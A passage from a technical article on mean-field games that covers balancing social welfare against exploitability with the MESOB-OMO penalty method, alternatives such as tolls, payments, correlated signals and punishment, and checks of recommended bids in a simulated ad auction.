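| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Exploitability is not convex here because it rises between two of its lowest points, which a convex function can't do. It also has a kink at p = 0.5, where the better app changes and the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Gradient methods use the slope to choose their steps. The slope doesn't shrink close to the kink, so a method with a fixed step size keeps jumping from one side to the other.

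In games with several time steps, even welfare can be a complicated function of the policy, because the share of agents in a state depends on the product of the probabilities that the policy assigned at earlier steps.

### Replacing the policy with an occupation measure

An occupation measure d gives the share of the population, d_t(s, a), that is in state s and takes action a at time t. The distribution now covers actions as well as states, so rewards and transition probabilities become r(s, a, d_t) and P(s' | s, a, d_t). The average total reward is

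Σ d_t(s, a) × r(s, a, d_t),

where the sum runs over all times, states and actions. The measure has to be consistent with how agents move:

Σ_a d_0(s, a) = μ_0(s)

Σ_a d_{t+1}(s', a) = Σ d_t(s, a) × P(s' | s, a, d_t).

The planner recovers a policy by normalising:

π_t(a | s) = d_t(s, a) ÷ Σ_{a'} d_t(s, a').

If no agents are in state s, the formula doesn't apply and the planner can choose any action there.

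The agents don't have to be identical. Guo and colleagues make an advertiser's fixed characteristics, such as its product category, part of its state. Because they assume that every possible starting state contains some agents, zero average exploitability means that no agent can gain, whatever state it starts in.

### Turning a maximum into a minimum

Exploitability has kinks because it involves a maximum over departures. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *MF-OMO*, showed how to avoid this maximum when the aim is to find an equilibrium. They replace the maximum in the backward recursion for the best departure with inequalities, so v_t(s) can now be any number at least as large as the most an agent can still earn. It is enough to require

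v_t(s) ≥ r(s, a, d_t) + Σ P(s' | s, a, d_t) × v_{t+1}(s')

for every action a, with v_H = 0 as before. Let z_t(s, a) be the left side minus the right side. When the v's are as low as possible, z_t(s, a) is what an agent loses by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

For any consistent d, an identity in Guo and Laurière (2026), *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, links these quantities:

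Σ μ_0(s) × v_0(s) − Σ d_t(s, a) × r(s, a, d_t) = Σ z_t(s, a) × d_t(s, a).

The left side is an upper limit on what a departing agent could earn, minus what agents earn on average. The right side, called the complementarity term, is therefore at least as large as exploitability, and equals it when the v's are as low as possible. A solver can minimise this term over v and z without first computing the best departure.

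In Pigou's network, let rewards be negative travel times, and let p be the share of drivers on the fast road. The lowest possible v is −p, so z is 0 for the fast road and 1 − p for the slow road. A share 1 − p of drivers take the slow road, so the complementarity term is (1 − p)², which equals the exploitability.

### The full objective

The planner could now minimise −λ1 × W(d) + λ2 × Σ z_t(s, a) × d_t(s, a), subject to the consistency conditions and the equation that defines z. But rewards and transitions can depend on d, which generally makes these constraints non-convex. Guo and colleagues therefore replace them with penalties and

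minimise −λ1 × W(d) + λ2 × Σ z_t(s, a) × d_t(s, a) + ρ1 × C(d) + ρ2 × B(v, z, d).

C(d) is the sum of the squared errors in the consistency conditions:

C(d) = Σ_s [Σ_a d_0(s, a) − μ_0(s)]² + Σ_{t,s'} [Σ_a d_{t+1}(s', a) − Σ_{s,a} d_t(s, a) × P(s' | s, a, d_t)]².

B(v, z, d) does the same for the equation that defines z:

B(v, z, d) = Σ_{t,s,a} [v_t(s) − r(s, a, d_t) − Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a, d_t) × v_{t+1}(s') − z_t(s, a)]².

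Only simple constraints remain. With S states, A actions, H time steps and a largest absolute reward of r_max, they are:

1. At each time step, the entries of d_t are non-negative and add up to 1.
2. The entries of z are non-negative and add up to at most SA(H² − H + 2) × r_max.
3. The square root of the sum of the squared v's is at most SH(H + 1) × r_max ÷ 2.

After each gradient step, the solver projects d, z and v onto these constraints, meaning it moves them to the nearest values that meet them. Projection is fast because it doesn't involve the game's transitions. Guo and Laurière use a larger limit for z, SAH(H + 1) × r_max. The larger limit is safer because it is the sum of the bounds on the individual z's in *MF-OMO*, and a limit that is too low could exclude a valid solution.

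The new objective is smooth if welfare, rewards and transitions are smooth in d. In the messaging example, the kink at p = 0.5 becomes the parabola 2ρ2 × (p − 0.5)² once the solver has chosen the best v and z. The new problem is larger, with 50,400 variables for 100 states, ten actions and 24 steps, but each penalty term links only neighbouring time steps, so a computer can evaluate the terms in parallel.

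### Theorem 1: near-optimal solutions are approximately efficient

Theorem 1 assumes that welfare, rewards and transitions change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the distribution. It states that there is a constant C*, which depends only on the game, with the following property. Suppose that both penalties satisfy

ρ > C* × λ2² × max{λ1, λ2, 1} ÷ ε²

and that the solver's objective is within ε of its minimum. Then the recovered policy is (ε/λ1, ε/λ2)-Pareto-efficient.

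Most of the proof consists of the weighted-sum argument for approximate efficiency. The remaining step is to show that the penalties keep the solver's variables close to values that a real policy could produce. Every policy's own occupation measure, together with the matching v and z, makes both penalties zero. A near-optimal solution can therefore have positive penalties only if the other two terms improve by about as much, and the range of those terms is limited, so C(d) and B(v, z, d) shrink in proportion to 1/ρ. Guo and colleagues also show that the complementarity term can understate the recovered policy's exploitability only by an amount proportional to the remaining errors. They prove the infinite-penalty case in full and say that the finite case follows by combining these results.

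Combining them carefully gives a better bound. Let R be the square root of C(d) + B(v, z, d). Suppose that W(d) overstates the recovered policy's welfare by at most K × R, and that the complementarity term understates its exploitability by at most K × R. With ρ1 = ρ2 = ρ, violating the constraints improves the first two terms by at most (λ1 + λ2) × K × R and costs ρ × R². The net benefit is therefore never more than

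(λ1 + λ2)² × K² ÷ (4ρ).

So the recovered policy's weighted sum falls short of the best possible by at most ε plus this amount. A penalty of (λ1 + λ2)² × K² ÷ (4ε) limits the total shortfall to 2ε, which is enough for the theorem's conclusion. By this argument, making ε ten times smaller requires penalties ten times as large, whereas Theorem 1's condition requires penalties 100 times as large. The new bound also includes λ1², which Theorem 1 leaves out. The term is needed because a heavier weight on welfare increases how much an inconsistent d can improve the weighted sum.

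### Theorem 2: the two extremes

Theorem 2 is the result that weighted solutions approach the best equilibrium as λ1 ÷ λ2 falls to zero, and the least exploitable social optimum as it grows without limit. For MESOB-OMO, ε also has to shrink to zero, and the penalties are

ρ = 2 × max{λ1², λ1λ2, λ1, λ2, 1} ÷ ε.

As λ1 ÷ λ2 falls, λ1 has to stay above some positive level. As the ratio grows, λ2 has to.

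The theorem describes only the limits, so it doesn't give the error for any particular pair of weights. Getting close to a limit can also make the problem hard to solve numerically. With λ1 = 1, λ2 = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives penalties of 20,000. Larger penalties make the gradient change faster, so a gradient method has to take smaller steps.

### Are the penalties large enough?

With both weights equal to 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, Theorem 1 requires penalties above 2,500 × C*. Guo and colleagues don't compute C*. In their auction experiment they tuned the penalties to ρ1 = 1 and ρ2 = 0.1, which would meet this condition only if C* were below 0.00004. The theorem therefore can't be used to guarantee the quality of their policies, though the policies may still be good, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

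Pigou's network is simple enough to show the effect of small penalties exactly. The consistency penalty is always zero there, so only ρ2 matters. The table gives the exact minimum of the penalised objective when both weights are 0.5 and travel times are in hours.

| ρ2 | Probability of taking the fast road | Average journey (minutes) | True exploitability (minutes) | Complementarity term (minutes) |
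|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 45.1 | 12.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 46.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 47.8 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 48.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 0.749 | 48.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 48.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

When ρ2 is 0.1, the solver gets a better objective value by setting every z to zero and incurring the penalty than by setting z to the true losses. The complementarity term then indicates an exact equilibrium, although a driver could save 12.4 minutes on average. This effectively lowers the weight on exploitability from 0.5 to 0.05.

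All the policies in this table are Pareto-efficient, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds even for the smallest penalty. But the planner still gets a much more exploitable compromise than the chosen weights specify. The planner could detect this by recomputing the recovered policy's exploitability, but not by checking Pareto efficiency.

Errors in consistency can matter even more, because they build up over time. Guo, Hu and Zhang bound the distance between the solver's d and the distribution that the recovered policy produces. With ten states and 24 steps, the bound at the last step is about 76 times the consistency error if agents' movements don't depend on the population. If they do, and a change in the distribution can change the transition probabilities by an equal amount, the bound is about 53 million times the error. Actual errors may be far smaller, but a small penalty term doesn't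 guarantee an accurate prediction.

### Local optima

Both theorems assume that the solver gets close to the global minimum. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this for a non-convex problem, and Guo and Laurière warn that even the equilibrium-only version can have local minima that are not equilibria.

The messaging example has such a trap for the planner. With both weights equal to 0.5 and large penalties, a small-step method that starts with p between about 0.375 and 0.625 ends at the even split, where welfare is half what it would be if everyone used the same app. The objective there is 0.25 above its minimum, or 25 times a tolerance of 0.01, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. With ρ2 = 0.1, the trap disappears, and the solver moves to a single app from almost any starting point. Small penalties can help at the beginning of a run, even though the final answer requires large ones.

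A planner who only wants an equilibrium can tell when they have found one, because the objective is zero exactly at an equilibrium. This test no longer works once welfare is added to the objective, because the planner doesn't know the lowest possible value in advance. Finding the best mean-field equilibrium is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve this problem in general unless P = NP.

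Guo, Hu and Zhang prove that projected gradient descent converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and the game is suitably smooth. They also tested how the starting point affects the result in a game with five states and at least three equilibria. They drew 20 random starting points near each of the three and ran a faster gradient method called NAdam. At least 95% of the runs in each group reached an approximate equilibrium. But even from the closest starting points, 20% to 35% of the runs ended nearer to a different equilibrium from the one they started beside, as did 55% to 75% of those from the most distant. A single run therefore gives little information about which other solutions exist.

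### Games that don't need penalties

For some congestion games, the planner can avoid both the penalties and the local optima. Suppose agents' movements don't depend on the population, rewards are linear in the distribution, and welfare is the average reward. Suppose also that crowding lowers rewards, in the sense that for any two distributions m and m',

Σ [r(s, a, m) − r(s, a, m')] × [m(s, a) − m'(s, a)] ≤ 0.

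Guo and Laurière call a strict version of this condition Lasry–Lions monotonicity. In Pigou's network, the left side is −(p − p')², so the condition holds. It fails in the messaging example, where players prefer popular choices.

The planner can then use the left side of the identity above in place of the complementarity term:

minimise −λ1 × W(d) + λ2 × [Σ μ_0(s) × v_0(s) − W(d)],

subject to the consistency conditions and the inequalities for v. These constraints are now linear in d and v, and W is concave, so the whole problem is a convex quadratic programme. Standard software finds its global optimum. The planner can also set an exploitability budget by requiring the expression in square brackets to be at most ε. MESOB-OMO is a poor choice for these games, because the products of z and d make its objective non-convex even though the original problem is convex.

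### A procedure for other games

1. Choose the weights according to how much welfare a unit of exploitability is worth, then set the tolerance ε.
2. Solve the two extreme problems. Setting λ1 to zero gives an approximate equilibrium, and setting λ2 to zero gives a policy with high welfare.
3. Prepare at least ten starting policies, including both extremes, the policy in current use and several random ones. For each, compute the distribution it produces, the best-response values v and the losses z. Both penalties are then zero at the start.
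4. Set both penalties to roughly the size of the larger weight, and run projected gradient descent or a faster variant until progress stalls.
5. Recover the policy by normalising d. In states that d says nobody visits, use the best response, since some agents may in fact get there.
6. Simulate the recovered policy in the mean-field model and compute its true welfare and exploitability. Compare them with W(d) and the complementarity term. If the differences, multiplied by the weights, are not well below ε, raise the penalties tenfold and continue from the current solution.
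7. Keep the policy with the highest true value of λ1 × W − λ2 × E across all the starting points. If the best few runs disagree, add more starting points.
8. Repeat for other weights, using each solution as a starting point for the next, and discard any policy that another beats on both objectives.

The sixth step matters most because the planner measures the effect of the penalties directly, and so can judge them without knowing the constant in Theorem 1. The planner still can't tell from this step how far the policy is from the best possible one.

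The choice of solver can make a large difference. Guo, Hu and Zhang tested several solvers on an epidemic model in which people decide whether to go out or keep their distance. Their formulation with Adam, another fast gradient method, quickly cut exploitability below 1% of its starting value. Established mean-field methods didn't reach that level in a comparable running time.

Other methods can still provide good starting points for the equilibrium end, but their performance depends on the game and the settings. Guo and Laurière simulated a crowd moving through a concert room. One method they tested was online mirror descent, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. It reached the lowest exploitability of the methods tested under mild congestion. With congestion ten times as strong and no randomness in people's movements, the same settings left exploitability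 high.

### Later methods

More recent work mostly improves one side of the planner's problem. On the stability side, *MF-OML* (2024) rewrites the equilibrium conditions so that algorithms converge from any starting point if the game is monotone. Guo and Laurière also describe a particle-swarm method that uses many candidate policies to search for low exploitability without gradients. A planner could apply this kind of search directly to the weighted sum. That would avoid penalties but still wouldn't guarantee a global optimum.

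To optimise welfare in continuous-time models, *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) enlarges the set of possible population movements into a convex set of measures. If the welfare objective is also concave, the solution gives an upper limit on the welfare of any policy. The planner can use this limit to bound how far a computed policy is from the best weighted sum, but the bound may be loose when stability and welfare conflict.

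Stackelberg mean-field games come closer to combining the two sides. A leader moves first, and a large population of followers responds. In *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (2022), Guo, Hu and Zhang describe the followers with an occupation measure and require their policy to be an ε-equilibrium. This resembles an exploitability budget, but the leader's action can change the followers' game, while a planner in MESOB only recommends a policy within a fixed game.

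Two papers study leaders and followers in continuous time. *Nonlinear Open-Loop Mean field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game* (2025) lets the leader's action directly affect how each follower's state changes. *Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean Field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game with Applications* (2025) covers leaders and followers who see only imperfect signals, and proves that its strategies form an approximate equilibrium when the number of followers is finite. In both, the leader has its own objective and doesn't trade welfare against the followers' exploitability.

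## Changing incentives or coordination instead of tolerating exploitability

MESOB keeps the game fixed and allows plans that some players could gain by leaving. Besides recommending a plan, some planners can change the players' payoffs, pay them, send them a shared signal or rely on threats of punishment. These planners may achieve high welfare with a plan that nobody wants to leave.

### Blending private and social costs

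One way to make a plan stable is to make players bear part of the harm they cause to others. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, study this idea in what they call λ-interpolated mean-field games. Each agent minimises

(1 − λ) × private cost + λ × social cost,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the weights λ1 and λ2. The private cost takes everyone else's behaviour as given. The social cost is what the agent would pay if everybody adopted the same policy. Setting λ to 0 gives the original game, and setting it to 1 gives the social optimum.

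The equilibrium is the same as if each agent paid λ times the harm they do to others. When a share p of Pigou's drivers take the fast road, each of them delays the others by p hours in total, so the charge is λp. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when p + λp = 1, which gives p = 1/(1 + λ).

If crowding lowers rewards in the Lasry–Lions sense, the average social cost never rises as λ increases. Carmona and colleagues also give convexity conditions under which the equilibrium changes continuously with λ, so a regulator could phase in the charges without sudden changes in behaviour.

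People may also care about others without being charged. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) uses a more general blend to explain why communities that share a fishery often avoid overfishing it, although purely selfish agents would overfish. Its λ is reversed, so 1 means fully selfish.

### Why λ is not an exploitability budget

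In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a similar blend gives each player their own payoff plus λ times the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 0.6 + 0.6λ and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better when λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating yields λ and defecting yields 0.2 + 0.2λ, so cooperation is better when λ is above 1/4.

| λ | Equilibrium of the blended game | Social welfare | Exploitability in the original game |
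|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 0.4 | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, the other defects | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 1.2 | 0.4 |

In the middle range of λ, there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. At λ = 0.5, each cooperates with probability 2/3, and exploitability in the original game is 0.22. So λ alone doesn't determine how exploitable the result is.

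The same λ can also lead to very different levels of exploitability in different games. With λ = 0.7, both players cooperate whether a lone defector receives 1 or 0.61, but exploitability is 0.4 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

If the planner computes an equilibrium of the blended game but only recommends it, the players still face their original payoffs, so the planner has to measure exploitability in the original game. If the planner imposes the charges, the players are playing the blended game, and none of them gains by deviating alone from the equilibrium.

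### Tolls on road networks

Traffic planners have long looked for routes that are efficient without being too unfair to individual drivers. In 2005, Jahn and colleagues proposed constrained system-optimal routing, which minimises total travel time but allows only routes whose "normal length" is at most a chosen multiple of the shortest. Normal length is a fixed quantity, such as distance or the travel time on empty roads. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021), Jalota, Solovey and colleagues object that congestion can make actual travel times far more unequal than this limit suggests. Constrained system-optimal routing is also NP-hard.

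Their alternative, interpolated traffic assignment, minimises

λ × (total travel time) + (1 − λ) × Σ ∫ t_e(y) dy,

where t_e(y) is the travel time on road e when y drivers use it, and each integral runs from zero to the road's actual traffic. (They call the parameter α.) The sum of integrals has no obvious meaning of its own, but selfish drivers end up minimising it. The whole problem is convex, and its solution is the equilibrium that results when each road has a toll of λ × x_e × t_e'(x_e), where x_e is its traffic. If drivers value time differently, a linear programme finds tolls that support the same traffic.

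Jalota and colleagues measure unfairness as the ratio of travel times on the slowest and fastest routes that drivers use between the same two places. If travel times are polynomials of degree m, this ratio is at most 1 + mλ. In Pigou's network it is exactly 1 + λ. The argument behind the bound also covers unused routes, so no driver can cut their travel time by more than a fraction mλ/(1 + mλ) by switching. On roads, λ therefore limits the relative gain from switching, but only because the planner knows how steeply travel times can rise. The limit can be loose. For the standard degree-four formula and λ = 0.1, it is 29%.

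In tests on six real road networks, the method could halve unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time. Each run took 0.03 to 0.33 seconds, compared with 18 to 74 seconds for the method of Jahn and colleagues. This makes it about 90 to 670 times as fast, somewhat less than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the paper's text. Interpolation also gave lower total travel times at most levels of unfairness, though the older method did better on two networks when high unfairness was acceptable. Unfairness can jump when a slight change in λ brings a new route into use, so the planner should try many values of λ and measure the unfairness of each solution.

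Tolls can leave drivers no better off. In Pigou's network, time and toll on the fast road always add up to one hour, which is what everybody spent before the tolls, so the entire benefit is in the revenue. With λ = 1, the average driver saves 15 minutes and pays tolls worth 15 minutes. Drivers therefore gain only if the planner returns the money in a way that doesn't depend on the road they choose.

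### If part of the population leaves

A planner who can't charge tolls needs to know what happens when some people ignore the optimal plan. Carmona and colleagues define the price of instability as one agent's gain from leaving the social optimum, which is the optimum's exploitability. They show that it is zero only in unusual cases. It can also be tiny while the price of anarchy is huge, so agents may have little incentive to leave the optimum even when welfare would be much lower at equilibrium.

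p-partial mean-field games model larger departures. In these games, a share of the population acts selfishly, knowing how large that share is, and the rest follow the plan that would be optimal if everyone complied. Suppose the plan splits drivers evenly between Pigou's two roads, and a share k abandons it. Those who leave all take the fast road, which then takes 30 + 30k minutes, while those who stay with the plan average 45 + 15k minutes. If a tenth leave, they need 33 minutes and the others average 46.5. Those who leave do better than under full compliance until half the population has left, and better than those who stay until everyone has left. If people keep responding to this difference, everyone ends up on the fast road and the trip takes an hour.

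### Paying players to follow the plan

Exploitability indicates how much a planner would have to pay to keep players from deviating. Suppose the planner can see what players do and can pay them but not fine them. If player i could gain g_i(x) by leaving a deterministic policy x, the planner must pay at least g_i(x) for staying, because the player keeps that gain even if deviators are paid nothing. The total payment is therefore at least the sum of the players' gains, called NashConv, rather than just the largest gain.

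In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation requires paying each player 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The one-sided policy requires paying only 0.2, to the cooperator. Compared with mutual defection, the first 0.2 of payments therefore raises welfare by 0.6, and the next 0.6 raises it by only another 0.2.

For a randomised policy, the planner can compensate players for each inferior action, and the average payment again equals the gain from leaving. Suppose the planner sends 10% of Pigou's drivers to the slow road and pays each of them the equivalent of the six minutes they lose. The payments average 36 seconds per driver over the whole population, and the average journey is 5.4 minutes shorter. Unlike tolls, the payments leave every driver better off, since travel time minus any payment comes to 54 minutes for each. But somebody has to fund the payments, and they could attract people who wouldn't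 otherwise travel.

Making a plan stable doesn't ensure that players will reach it, since a game can have other equilibria. A promise of payment can help even if the planner never has to pay. In the Stag Hunt, the planner can promise 0.51 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag is then better than hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, so both hunt stag and the planner pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) showed that only Nash equilibria can be obtained this way without actual payments, according to *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023).

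Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to players who learn over many rounds, assuming only that each player's average regret shrinks to zero. After every round, a mediator pays players a small reward for playing the target equilibrium and compensates them for harm from others' deviations. This makes following the target each player's best choice whatever the others do. Any fixed total budget is too small if the game lasts long enough, but the average payment per round can shrink to zero.

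In one-round games played T times, both the average payment and the distance from a deterministic target equilibrium shrink as T^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Steering is harder in multi-stage games if the mediator sees only the moves players actually make, not what they would have done in situations that did not arise. The guaranteed rate then falls to T^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds, and the maximum payment per round must grow with T. To reach equilibria in which players randomise, the mediator must also advise them.

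These vanishing payments work because the target is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the planner would have to keep paying 0.8 per round indefinitely.

### A signal for a large population

A random signal can raise welfare without payments or exploitability if players commit to following it before seeing it. *Cooperation, Correlation and Competition in Ergodic N-Player Games and Mean-Field Games* (Cannerozzi and Ferrari, 2024) examines this in a model that could describe firms investing in advertising. Each firm's goodwill fluctuates, and it decays unless the firm pays to rebuild it. A firm's profit rises with its own goodwill and with the population's long-run average, so investing is more worthwhile when others invest too.

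The mediator draws a target for the population average and recommends an investment policy that achieves it. A firm that refuses to commit knows only the probabilities of the targets, so it can't match its investment to everyone else's. This disadvantage lets the mediator sustain higher investment, on average, than in the Nash equilibrium.

For one set of parameters, the best plans Cannerozzi and Ferrari found improved on the Nash equilibrium by about 17% of the cooperative reward when firms kept their goodwill above a recommended floor, and by about 12% when firms invested at a steady recommended rate. According to the model's formulas, the Nash equilibrium achieves only about 7% of the cooperative reward, so the plans reach roughly 24% and 19%. This is a large improvement, but it leaves most of the potential welfare unused. Cannerozzi and Ferrari tried only signals with a gamma distribution,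 so other signals might do better. The cooperative reward appears to be an upper limit that no correlated plan reaches, though they show this only numerically.

They also find correlated plans for parameters at which no Nash equilibrium exists. In a finite population, firms can gain only a little by refusing to commit, and this gain shrinks to zero as the population grows.

In other games, no signal can improve on the Nash equilibrium. Pigou's road network with a large population of drivers is an example. Suppose the planner randomly draws the share p of drivers to send on the fast road. A driver who always takes that road instead of following the signal saves (1 − p)² hours on average. Drivers therefore have no reason to ignore the signal only if it always sends everyone on the fast road, which is the Nash equilibrium.

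### Threats of punishment

When players meet repeatedly, they can punish anyone who deviates. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end, and each cooperates until either one defects, and then both defect forever. Defecting gains a player 0.4 now and loses 0.4 in every later round. If players discount future payoffs by a factor d per round, cooperation is stable when d is at least 0.5. An action that is highly exploitable in a single round can therefore be part of an exact equilibrium of the repeated game.

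The threat works only if players notice deviations. If they notice a deviation with probability z, cooperation requires d to be at least 1/(1 + z), which is about 0.91 when z is 0.1.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, automate the search for such plans in games with several stages. Users describe each agent's goal as a logical specification, for example "cross the intersection before the black car". An agent's score is the probability of achieving its goal, and welfare is the average score. The algorithm then works in two phases:

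1. For each subset of agents, it learns joint policies that aim to achieve all of that subset's goals, and ranks the results by welfare.
2. Starting with the best, it checks whether the other agents could punish each possible deviator. This is a zero-sum game in which the deviator maximises its own score and everyone else tries to minimise it. If no agent can gain more than a tolerance ε, the algorithm returns the policy together with the punishments.

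In one example, four cars approach an intersection with goals that can't all be met. A plan that satisfies three of the goals requires the black car to wait. But the black car can slip into a gap in the traffic, and the others can't stop it, so the algorithm rejects the plan. The algorithm eventually finds an equilibrium in which two cars achieve their goals.

Earlier methods for finding high-welfare equilibria from such specifications needed the game's transition probabilities, while this one needs only a simulator. Any policy it returns is, with high probability, an approximate equilibrium. But it may return nothing, and because it considers only a limited set of policies, it may miss a better equilibrium.

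More fundamentally, the second phase ignores the harm that punishing does to the punishers. Blocking an intersection to stop one car may also delay everyone else. If the deviator expects the others to give up, the threat won't deter it. A planner should therefore check that agents would be willing to punish, or program them to do so.

### What the planner has to control

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the result depends on which of these powers the planner has.

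| Method | What the planner must control | Highest welfare with no gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Blended costs** | Payoffs, through charges for harm to others | 1.2, if λ is at least 2/3 |
| **Payments** | Money, and a way to see who follows the plan | 1.2, at a cost of 0.8 per round |
| **Signal** | A random draw that players commit to in advance | 0.4 |
| **Punishment** | Repeated play in which players observe deviations | 1.2, if d is at least 0.5 and deviations are always noticed |

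A road authority can charge tolls, but a navigation service usually can't. The service could instead pay drivers who take slower routes or give them discounts, since it can see where they go. Threats work better among a few firms that interact often than among thousands of strangers. Signals require the least power, but the planner should first compute whether they help in the game.

Planners can also combine these methods with an exploitability budget. Suppose Pigou's drivers ignore savings of up to six minutes. Without payments, the planner can send 10% of them to the slow road, and the average journey takes 54.6 minutes. Paying each slow-road driver the equivalent of six minutes allows the planner to send 20% there. The average journey then falls to 50.4 minutes, and the payments, averaged over all drivers, are equivalent to 1.2 minutes each.

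## Checking a computed policy: the example of recommended bids

A solver can return wrong values for both the exploitability and the welfare of its policy, so a planner should check the policy before recommending it. Guo and colleagues tested MESOB on a simulated advertising auction small enough to check by hand.

### The auction and the recommended bids

In each auction, five advertisers drawn at random compete for one slot on a web page. Each advertisement has a click-through rate of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, which is the probability that a shopper clicks on it. Advertisers can bid $0, $1.25, $2.50, $3.75 or $5 per click, and each values a click at $2. The advertiser with the highest score (bid × click-through rate) wins the slot. For each click, the winner pays the second-highest score divided by its own click-through rate. If several advertisers tie for the highest score, a random draw picks the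 winner, who pays its own bid.

Let C, S and P be an advertiser's average clicks, sales and payments per auction. Apart from tiny constants that prevent division by zero, welfare is

(1/3) × [ln C + ln(S ÷ (C × P)) + ln(C × P)],

where the three terms represent shoppers, advertisers and the publisher. With equal weights on welfare and exploitability, the solver recommended these bids after 1,500 iterations:

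| Click-through rate | Recommended bid |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | $2.50 |
| 0.4 | $2.50 with probability 0.59, $3.75 with probability 0.41 |
| 0.2 | $0 (0.30), $1.25 (0.29), $2.50 (0.29) or $3.75 (0.11) |

(The last row adds up to 0.99 because of rounding.)

As the weight on welfare rose, publisher welfare increased, shopper welfare rose slightly, and advertiser welfare fell. Total welfare increased, and exploitability rose from near zero to roughly 0.12.

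Guo and colleagues also compared equilibrium bidding with a heuristic that ignores equilibria. It simulates auctions using past bids, then recommends the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the winning bids. The heuristic's exploitability was 0.2643, compared with 0.0046 for a policy from the equilibrium-only solver. The appendix reports another comparison, with 30 bidders, a click value of $5, and 20 possible bids and click-through rates. There, exploitability was 0.1356 for the heuristic and zero for the equilibrium policy, which was to bid $5. Neither comparison tests how well MESOB balances stability and welfare, because the equilibrium-only solver ignores welfare.

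The experiment has three main limits. The data are simulated, every advertiser follows the advice, and nothing changes over time, so budgets never run down. Because of this last simplification, the experiment doesn't test whether the solver can keep its predicted distribution consistent over many steps.

### Recompute exploitability exactly

The first check is to extract the policy, compute the distribution it produces, and find the best departure in the original game. *NashDreamer* (2026), for example, trains agents with a learned model of a game but computes exploitability on the true game, because errors in the learned model could otherwise hide profitable departures. A policy fails this check if its recomputed exploitability is well above the solver's figure or the planner's budget.

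In the auction, this means calculating the expected profit from five bids at each of three click-through rates. The figures here assume that the three rates are equally common, which is consistent with the range of shopper welfare that Guo and colleagues plot. An advertiser with a rate of 0.6 who follows the advice loses about 7.7 cents per auction, because it often pays $2.50 for a click worth $2. It would earn 0.7 cents by bidding $1.25, so departing from the advice gains it 8.4 cents. Departing gains an advertiser with a rate of 0.4 10.2 cents, and one with a rate of 0.2 almost nothing. The policy's exploitability is the average of these gains, about 6.2 cents.

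The calculation also reveals a problem with ties. The formulas in the appendix assume that each score comes from only one combination of bid and click-through rate, but a bid of $2.50 at a rate of 0.6 and a bid of $3.75 at a rate of 0.4 both score 1.5. The recommended policy has a welfare of −1.259 if a random draw settles these ties and −1.213 if the advertisement with the higher rate always wins them. That difference is nearly as large as the range of the published curve, from about −1.26 to −1.21.

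An exact best response is also the best only among the actions in the model. In this kind of auction, bidding exactly what a click is worth is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. That bid is $2, which is not on the model's list of bids. Adding it raises the recommended policy's exploitability from 0.062 to 0.067.

The error can be much larger in other auctions. An advertiser's payoff can jump when its bid passes a rival's, so a search over a finite list of bids can miss large gains (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024, *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*). Pieroth and Sandholm prove that a fine enough grid still gives a reliable upper bound on these gains if the jumps are spread out enough. This requires, among other things, that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly with an advertiser's private information. Their method needs only samples of that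 information and of the bids, and the sampling error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples.

### When the best response has to be learned

In very large games, a planner may have to train a learning algorithm to find a profitable departure. The gain it finds is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better departure may exist. A poorly trained algorithm finds little gain, which can make an unstable policy look stable.

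*Approximate exploitability* measures how large this error can be. Its method combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves. The researchers tested it on simple strategies in a two-player poker game where they could calculate the true exploitability. They also compared it with an older method that uses a hand-written poker rule.

| Strategy under test | Share of the true gain found by learning | Share found by the poker rule |
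|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Play at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method was better in every case. A planner should therefore try several and report the largest gain that any of them finds.

The same researchers also tried to exploit a chess program they had trained. The learning algorithm beat a version from early in training but found no way to beat later ones. They think the algorithm never won a game by chance, and so had no successes to learn from. Yet the chess program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so winning strategies against it probably existed.

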